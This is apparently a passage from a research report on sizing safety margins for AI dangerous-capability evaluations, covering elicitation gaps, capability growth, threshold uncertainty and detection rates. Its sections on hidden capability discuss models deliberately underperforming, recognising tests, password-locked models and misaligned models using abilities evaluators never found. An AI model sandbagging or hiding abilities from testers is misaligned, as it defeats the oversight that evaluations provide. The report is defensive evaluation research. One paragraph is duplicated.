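Capability inputs such as effective compute tend to grow by a percentage. A margin of a fixed number of operations that covers this year's growth would therefore cover only a fraction of next year's, while a fixed ratio would cover the same percentage growth each year. Task length has the same problem. Lewis notes that METR's estimates rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all of AI's previous progress measured in minutes, but it is 1.3 doublings, a large but believable step.

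Errors in such quantities multiply. If a test understates a model's capability by a factor of 2 and the model then grows by a factor of 4, it ends up at 8 times its measured level. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, since ln 2 + ln 4 = ln 8. If M and T are the logarithms of the measured and dangerous levels, and E, G and B are the logarithms of the factors, the earlier condition P(E + G > B) < p therefore applies unchanged.

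It is convenient to count in doublings, which are logarithms to base 2. The two errors in this example add up to three doublings, and Anthropic's old 6x buffer was 2.6, so it would have fallen short by 0.4. (A log scale needs a true zero, which effective compute and task length have. For test scores, log-odds do a similar job.)

### How many months a buffer lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor r each year, a buffer of b lasts

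12 × ln b / ln r months.

In its current policy, Anthropic gives an illustrative baseline of 3x more compute and 3x better algorithmic efficiency a year, or 9x in all. It counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years at the baseline, which is 81x (9 × 9), not 18x.

| Growth per year | 4x lasts | 6x lasts | 1.5x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15.1 months | 19.6 months | 4.4 months |
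| 9x (baseline) | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 30x | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 81x (doubled progress) | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

The 3x and 30x rows reflect how uncertain the baseline is. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by 4x or 5x a year, depending on which models they use as a reference, but their confidence intervals run from about 1x to 10x. Combined with 3x more compute a year, that gives a range of 3x to 30x a year, so a 6x buffer might last anywhere from six months to more than a year and a half.

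The last column is the worst-case margin under Anthropic's first policy. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of the trigger. At 9x a year, a 1.5x margin leaves about five weeks after that to act on the result, and at 81x it leaves a few days. The faster rate is a realistic possibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

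All these figures assume that the test was accurate. If it understated capability by a factor of two, the buffer is 3.8 months shorter at the baseline rate and 1.9 months shorter at the doubled rate.

The formula can also convert a length of time into a buffer. A developer that tests every six months and needs one more month to act has to cover seven months of growth. That takes a buffer of 3.6x if growth is 9x a year, and 13x if it is 81x. Doubling the pace of progress on a log scale, as from 9x to 81x, squares the required buffer, so a developer that keeps the same ratio through an acceleration in effect cuts its margin.

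### When the threshold is a range

The condition for B treats T as a known number, but nobody knows exactly where danger begins, partly because companies define the threshold differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, the forum's members broadly agree that danger begins when a model "significantly" helps non-experts to make a biological weapon, but they have not settled what counts as significant. They also use different baselines for comparison. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI the tools of 2021, and Amazon whatever else is publicly available now. With Amazon's baseline, the threshold rises as public tools improve, so each new model may seem to add little even while its absolute ability grows.

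The developer can address this kind of disagreement by choosing a definition and a baseline year and writing them down, so a wider margin is the wrong remedy.

The other reason is that tests are proxies for a real threat, whichever definition is chosen. Someone without a laboratory may have little use for the knowledge a model supplies in a test, in which case the true threshold is at a higher score than the developer thinks. General indexes can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index. The true threshold can also be at a lower score than the developer thinks, if the test demands a skill that a real attacker could do without. The Forum concludes that no single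 test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

To allow for this, let U be the distance by which the true dangerous level lies below T, with a negative value if it lies above. The model is then dangerous if M + E + G > T − U, and the condition for the margin becomes

P(E + G + U > B) < p.

Suppose that on Heron's scale E + G has the same normal distribution as before, with a median of 10 points and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 20. The developer's best guess for the dangerous level is 100, and it is 80% sure that the true value lies within some range around that. If U is also normal and independent of the other errors, the margins are:

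| Dangerous level (80% range) | Margin at p = 10% | Margin at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 90 to 110 | 24 | 36 |
| 80 to 120 | 32 | 51 |

A moderate range of uncertainty about the threshold adds little to the margin, because the test error and the threshold error will seldom both be large and in the same direction. Once that range is much wider than the test error, it accounts for most of the margin, and better testing will do little to reduce it.

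A simpler method is to measure from the bottom of the range. With a range of 90 to 110, the developer would subtract its usual 20 points from 90 and act at 70. This makes the margin 30 points instead of 24 and reduces the exceedance probability from 10% to about 3.5%. The method is reasonable for a developer that doesn't trust its own estimate of the range, as long as it doesn't then add U a second time.

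Another difference is that E and G vary from one model to the next, while U does not. An unlucky draw of E or G may be followed by a lucky one, but if T is 15 points too high, it stays that way for every model the developer tests until someone finds the mistake.

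## Estimating how far tests understate a model's capability

A developer can measure the elicitation gap, E, by retesting a model with more effort to draw out its capabilities and seeing how much the score rises. In published comparisons, the extra effort sometimes added less than one percentage point, and in one case it raised a score from 5% to 71%. Much of this variation comes from how thorough the first test was, so E depends on the test as well as the model.

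A score can be too low for several reasons. The testers may use weak prompts or tools, stop the model too soon, or give it one attempt where an attacker would make fifty. The model may refuse a task it could do, or recognise the test and do worse than it could. Someone may also invent a better method after the test.

### Enhancements as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. To compare methods that help on different tasks, they measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by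 the same amount. For example, if a prompting method raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5x.

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If testers had missed one 5x enhancement, Anthropic's old 6x buffer would have shrunk to 1.2x. A 20x enhancement would have taken a model from the alert threshold to more than three times the dangerous threshold.

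The typical E is probably smaller than this suggests. Davidson and colleagues surveyed known methods and ran no experiments of their own, and researchers seldom publish methods that fail. A competent developer also uses the known methods in its own tests, so only the methods it missed count towards E.

METR ran one in 2024. It found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved the model's performance as an agent roughly as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while METR's work on scaffolding added much less. In this report's notation, a new version released by the developer counts as growth, so only the smaller gain from METR's scaffolding counts toward E.

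Scaffolding can have a much larger effect than that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can only establish a lower bound on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They are right that tests can't prove an upper bound, but a margin only requires that E + G rarely exceed B. Past gaps are some evidence of how often that will happen, though weak evidence about methods unlike any in the record.

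### Computing time and repeated attempts

Recent models can work on one task for hours, so a test result depends heavily on how long evaluators let them work. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much capability such limits hide by giving models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker with one target can easily afford that, while a tester has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

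AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as task length. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The larger budget alone increased the task length by a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings.

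The effect is this large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for a dangerous threshold.

The gap varies widely between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five tests outside hacking, with ten runs per task. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the runs, told the model whether each answer was right.

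| Test | Typical token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
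| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

(The two gains come from the same runs and overlap, so nobody should add them. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the paper gives it as 11.7 ± 11.0.)

The gains on the two software tests are small because the typical token limit is already generous. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, going to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. A developer therefore can't reuse a gap from another study without checking how much effort went into that study's first result.

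More computing time also doesn't help on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared a hacking test with a test of investigating attacks as a defender would. Success in hacking rose with spending, but on the defensive test more expensive runs did not reliably do better. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In the McFadyen study, repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks. This part of E is therefore probably smaller for biology, although none of these experiments tested that.

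Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, which is AISI's most troublesome finding for setting a margin. Among models released over the past year, task length grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, or about 2.6 doublings a year. If that rate still holds, the gap between the two measurements widens by about 1.5 doublings a year. A developer that keeps the same token limit and uses last year's E will then set its margin too low.

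### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and it scores how efficiently a model plays compared with humans. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one.

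A test can understate a model's capability because of ordinary settings in the software that runs it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also discarded the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

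An outside team then got much better results from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. The model scored 95.35%.

| Same model, different use | First score | Later score | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
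|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, new scaffolding | 5% | 71% | 14.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's two settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Zeng and colleagues | 13.3% | 95.35% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, adapted setup | 49.8% | 97.5% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 70.3% | 100% | 1.4 | no finite value |

The ratio of two percentages is a poor record of E, because a model that starts at 70% can't improve by more than a factor of 1.4. Log-odds avoid this until the score reaches 100%, and then nobody can say how large the gap is. (ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency and not the share of tasks solved, so the log-odds in its rows are only a rough guide.)

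ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, deliberately uses a plain setup to compare companies on equal terms. OpenAI already uses the two settings in its products, so the 30-point gap doesn't show that its own safety tests understate its models by that much. The risk of understating capability is greater for an outside evaluator or regulator who tests every model with the same generic software. OpenAI says it had previously traced low scores on a public test to the same cause.

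ARC Prize's figures also show a weakness in extrapolation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the top three levels scored 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. A tester extrapolating from those scores would have guessed that more effort might bring about 65%. On the adapted setup, the model scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off. The gains from one kind of effort are a poor guide to the gains from another, so a tester has to vary the software as well as the budget.

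Tests can understate a model's capability because they lack a combination of improvements rather than a single one. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 using an openly available model and a single graphics processor for nine hours, and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. Testers who try improvements one at a time and drop each one that adds little may miss such a combination.

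### Whose effort the test has to match

How hard a developer needs to try to elicit a hidden capability depends on what could bring it out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to find an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to find a limit on the dangerous behaviour that could emerge in real use, whether or not a human tries to bring it out.

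To estimate E for human misuse, the developer mainly has to compare the number and skill of its testers with those of likely attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse the model. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would attempt the same thing, and are probably better at it. E for misuse can be smaller than the full gap between the model's test results and its potential, because capabilities that no attacker could extract don't matter for misuse.

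The comparison holds only while the model and the available methods stay the same. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. If someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, the developer can still find out that it has become more dangerous but can no longer withdraw it, so E has to cover every method that anyone will invent while the model remains useful.

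Outnumbering the attackers does not help with behaviour that might emerge only in deployment, so the developer has to list the reasons the model might underperform in a test and argue that its methods have removed them. The model may hold back on purpose, retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how humans work when another strategy would suit it better. The two main remedies are to prompt a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request, and to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

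Helpful-only training deals fairly well with refusals, because it can include some dangerous tasks and correct the model when it declines them. Fine-tuning is stronger but depends on the quality of the training signal. Redwood notes that models taking RE-Bench, a test of AI research, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such a model to copy human demonstrations could therefore make it perform worse.

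In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, and fine-tuning on one hidden skill could also bring back others. When they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding the better answers) often worked too, but less reliably.

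This is reassuring for skills that humans can demonstrate. It is weaker evidence about a model that exceeds its testers, or one that holds back for reasons of its own, because the experimenters had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. Past gaps also tell us little about such models, since they mostly come from better tools and larger budgets. A developer that suspects a model recognises its tests should treat the score as unreliable until it has resolved the suspicion, rather than add a few points to E.

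### Can outsiders do better than the developer?

Google uses its own progress in speeding up AI research as evidence of how capable a model is at that work, because it expects no outsider to try much harder. This argument has some force because Google's researchers can change the model itself, have enormous computing power, and want the model to succeed. Few people who test biological or hacking skills have as strong a motive to make the model succeed.

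The argument is somewhat persuasive. Google's researchers can change the model itself, have enormous computing power, and want the model to succeed. Few people who test models for biological or hacking skills have a comparable motive to see them succeed.

However, equal effort doesn't guarantee equal results. On ARC-AGI-3, Zeng and colleagues got far more out of GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI did. This doesn't refute Google, because OpenAI had only changed two settings and wasn't aiming for the highest score, and puzzle games are not AI research. But it shows that a developer can miss a very large improvement that outsiders find. Redwood also doubts that any developer can stand in for the whole machine learning research community, which could include every user of a published or stolen model.

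When Google assesses a new model, its researchers may also have had little time to use it, so their progress mostly reflects earlier models.

The argument's most serious limitation is that it covers only the capabilities humans can extract. Google's framework treats AI research together with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use abilities its evaluators never discovered. Google's experience supports a small E for people using its models to speed up research, but provides very little evidence about a model acting on its own.

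### A procedure for estimating the gap

A developer can build its estimate of E in six steps.

1. Describe the adversary: how much money, time and skill they have, which tools they can use, and whether they can fine-tune the model.
2. Test the same model at several levels of effort. Vary the token budget, the number of attempts and the surrounding software, and include a version that doesn't refuse.
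3. Plot the score against the logarithm of the budget for each setup.
4. If the curve is still rising, extend it to the budget the adversary could afford.
5. Keep the tasks and the model, and compare the first result with the best that anyone later achieves with that model.
6. Record the ratio of the later result to the first, what caused the change and how many months it took.

The second step need not cost much more than a single large test. *Beyond Success Rate* obtains results for small budgets by taking finished runs and working out afterwards what each would have achieved under a lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves in a similar way, and they measure the remaining slope as

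g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2),

where y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget tested. The result is the expected gain from a tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak if g is below 1 point. All ten models in their set of hacking tasks were still above that at 50 million tokens.

Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points, and an adversary with 500 million tokens would get about 53%. Eight months later, an outside team publishes better scaffolding, and the same model reaches 65% on the same tasks. The odds of success have risen from 0.75 at 43% to 1.86 at 65%, a ratio of 2.5. The value of E to record is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.9. The extrapolation to 53% accounts for 0.4 of this, and the other 0.5 was not predicted.

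If the developer reports the extrapolated score of 53% as its measured level M, E should include only the gain beyond that score. Adding the full 0.9 would count the extrapolated gain twice. For time horizons, the developer can use the ratio of task lengths directly.

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a test budget using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra spending goes into runs that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for economical testing, but it doesn't mark the limit of the model's capability, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay far more.

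### What makes the estimate too low or too high

The ratios in this kind of record tend to be too low for recent models, because outsiders have had less time to improve them. The record needs to show the time elapsed beside each ratio, so that readers don't treat a model tested three months ago with no later gain as equivalent to one that people have worked on for two years. The ratios can also be too low because criminals who find a better method won't publish it, and honest researchers may be unable to try dangerous tasks on a released model that blocks them.

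The tests also run out of hard tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, two models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited hacking suite, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's researchers said that removing the cap would push success rates too high to calculate time horizons reliably. When scores with and without the cap are both near the maximum, a small gap between them is weak evidence that the capped test understates capability only slightly.

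Other practices make E too high. Zeng and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning effort on the games where it had scored below 80, and kept the better score for each game. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with success if any of its answers was right, even when it had no way of knowing which one. When they counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, success fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best of many attempts is fair only if the attacker can recognise success, as a hacker usually can.

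The later result must also come from the same model. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on ARC-AGI-3 by combining Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, so that figure doesn't establish E for either model. Gains from fine-tuning are similarly ambiguous, because fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. This difference hardly matters for human misuse, because the gain counts if the adversary could afford the same fine-tuning.

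The largest upward bias probably comes from selective reporting, since people are more likely to write about a jump from 5% to 71% than about a model that nobody managed to improve. A developer that collects its values of E from published surprises will overestimate the typical gap, so its record should include every model it has tested, with a ratio of 1 wherever later attempts failed to improve the result.

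## Estimating how much capability grows before the next test

Growth between tests, G, depends on how fast capability rises and how long the developer relies on an old score. That length of time is the exposure period. It starts on the day evaluators take the copy of the model they will test, and ends when the developer has acted on the following test. It therefore consists of the testing interval, the time to run and analyse the next test, and the time to put safeguards in place. If capability doubles every d months, then

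G = (interval + analysis + safeguards) / d,

measured in doublings.

Suppose a developer tests every six months, then needs one month to analyze the results and two more to install safeguards. Its exposure period is nine months. If capability doubles every four months, G is 2.25 doublings, or 4.8x. A developer that counted only the six months between tests would expect 1.5 doublings, or 2.8x, and its margin would be too small even if its estimate of the doubling time were correct.

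METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. These should in theory take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because staff first have to find suitable software for the model, then restart runs that broke and check by hand whether the model cheated.

Both the rate and the period are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the relative error in G is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors. For example, if the rate is 3 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 1, and the period is nine months with a standard deviation of two months, then G is 2.25 doublings with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the spread is roughly normal, there is a one-in-ten chance that G exceeds 3.4 doublings, or about 11x, which is more than twice the central estimate of about 4.8x.

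### How fast capability has been growing

The longest record is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for the first part of 2025.

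G depends heavily on which of these figures is used. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the fastest rate doubled, and is not an estimate from any source.

| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 1.3 doublings (2.4x) | 0.9 doublings (1.8x) |
| 135 days (early 2025) | 2.0 doublings (4.1x) | 1.4 doublings (2.6x) |
| 3.5 months (models from 2024 on) | 2.6 doublings (5.9x) | 1.7 doublings (3.3x) |
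| 1.75 months (if that rate doubled) | 5.1 doublings (35x) | 3.4 doublings (11x) |

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that stretches every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look slower than it was.

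General test scores also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead, which is close to the forecast a developer has to make. On three measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

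Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact rate. It also warns that the three faster measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on these tasks directly. METR's November 2026 update showed a similar pattern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth stayed exponential on some tasks but models were weaker where the work needed judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A developer should probably use the fast rates for hacking, where success is easy to check, but has less reason to use them for slow laboratory work.

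Two neighbouring models are not enough to estimate a rate of capability growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). The 2-point difference is much smaller than the width of either interval.

### Whether growth sped up again in 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

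That factor of seven doesn't belong in the formula for G, because loss is on a different scale from capability and leaves out everything a model learns in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A developer relying on loss during those years would have missed most of the growth in capability.

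The general capability indexes don't show the 2026 break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. I find this quite plausible, but it does little to reassure me about margins. Nine months at the new rate reduced loss as much as more than five years at the old rate. A margin set in units of loss from the old trend would have failed whether or not the cause was a one-off. The cause does matter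 for the *next* period, because OpenAI will eventually finish catching up, but AI might keep speeding up its own development.

The evidence behind the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is harder to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the public part of the evidence and finds that it also fits a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

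Google DeepMind reported steady progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. (In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.)

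*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the equivalent at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is a good reason not to apply a growth rate from one scale to another, but a weaker reason to use a smaller margin on a hacking test, because such a test resembles the tidy tasks on which models have improved fastest.

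Companies also speed up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous running thread begun in 2024, breaks down the ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training caused both changes. A developer should therefore start from its own models' trend, measured on the scale it uses for M, and treat a competitor's acceleration as a warning that its own progress may speed up too.

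### When the trend changes

Suppose a developer used the seven-month doubling time to set its margin for a nine-month exposure period, allowing for 1.3 doublings. If the doubling time falls to 3.5 months, growth reaches that allowance after four and a half months and totals 2.6 doublings by the end of the period.

Waiting for the change to appear in the data is not a good solution. METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and the break that Cotra and Denain place in February 2026 became public only in November. OpenAI could see its own figures sooner, but even a developer needs results from several models to tell a new trend from a single outlier.

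The alternative is to assign a probability to acceleration in advance. Suppose there is an 80% chance that capability keeps doubling every four months and a 20% chance that it starts doubling every two months. Ignoring other errors, G is 2.25 doublings in the first case and 4.5 in the second. A developer that accepts a 10% chance of failure needs a margin of 4.5 doublings, or 23x, to cover the faster case. If it thought acceleration was only 5% likely, 2.25 doublings would be enough. The required margin can depend heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

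Forecasts of capability growth can be too low even when they allow for a faster trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She had raised the figure from just under 20 in case the trend had sped up. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already looked "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, in two and a half months, half the time that a four-month doubling time would predict. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the data can't show whether this was a faster trend, a jump or noise.

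### Jumps between releases

A trend describes average growth, but capability reaches users in separate releases, and some bring much more than others. One way to include this is to write

G = (exposure period / d) + J,

where J is the amount by which growth exceeds or falls short of the trend. To estimate J, a developer can run successive models on one test with the same software and budget, fit a trend, and record how far each release lies from it. If it changes the software at the same time, it mixes growth with the elicitation gap.

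The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 2.3 in the roughly 11 months up to GPT-6 Astra. The step from 21% to 41.3% added another 1.0, or about four and a half months of progress at the earlier pace. (Opus and Fable are different lines of Claude models, so some of that step may be a difference between the lines.)

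On ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on its adapted setup in November. Its 70.3% on the standard setup is the better figure for measuring growth. Progress on that setup was very uneven, with a gain of about 2.4 in log-odds from GPT-5.6 Sol (13.3%) to GPT-6 Astra (62.7%) and only 0.3 from there to GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough because Sol's score covers only the public games. Still, a value of J based on the second gain would have been far too small to cover the first.

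Bounded scores can also make steady growth look like a jump. If log-odds rise by one unit every quarter, a model that starts at 2% goes to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The quarterly gain grows from 3 points to 23 even though log-odds rise at a constant rate. The gains then shrink because the test is running out of hard tasks, which a developer might mistake for slowing progress.

A score of 0% is no more informative than one of 100%, because the model may be one small improvement or several years away from its first success. A developer also needs harder tests before its models reach the top of the old ones, and it needs to run several models on both. Otherwise, it will have no growth rate for the period between the old tests and the new ones.

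### A model of late detection

Growth between tests is dangerous only if nobody notices it in time, so the quality of the tests matters as well as their timing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test for a level above the AI system's true level, y, never detects danger, so there are no false alarms. The other tests detect danger at a rate r, the test sensitivity, which may differ from level to level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

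The chance that this estimate is no higher than some level x is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y.

The evaluator misses the whole range from x to y only if every test in it fails. If sensitivity is a constant k, the integral is k(y − x). The estimate is then below the true capability by about 1/k on average once the system is far above the bottom of the scale, so doubling the sensitivity halves the bias.

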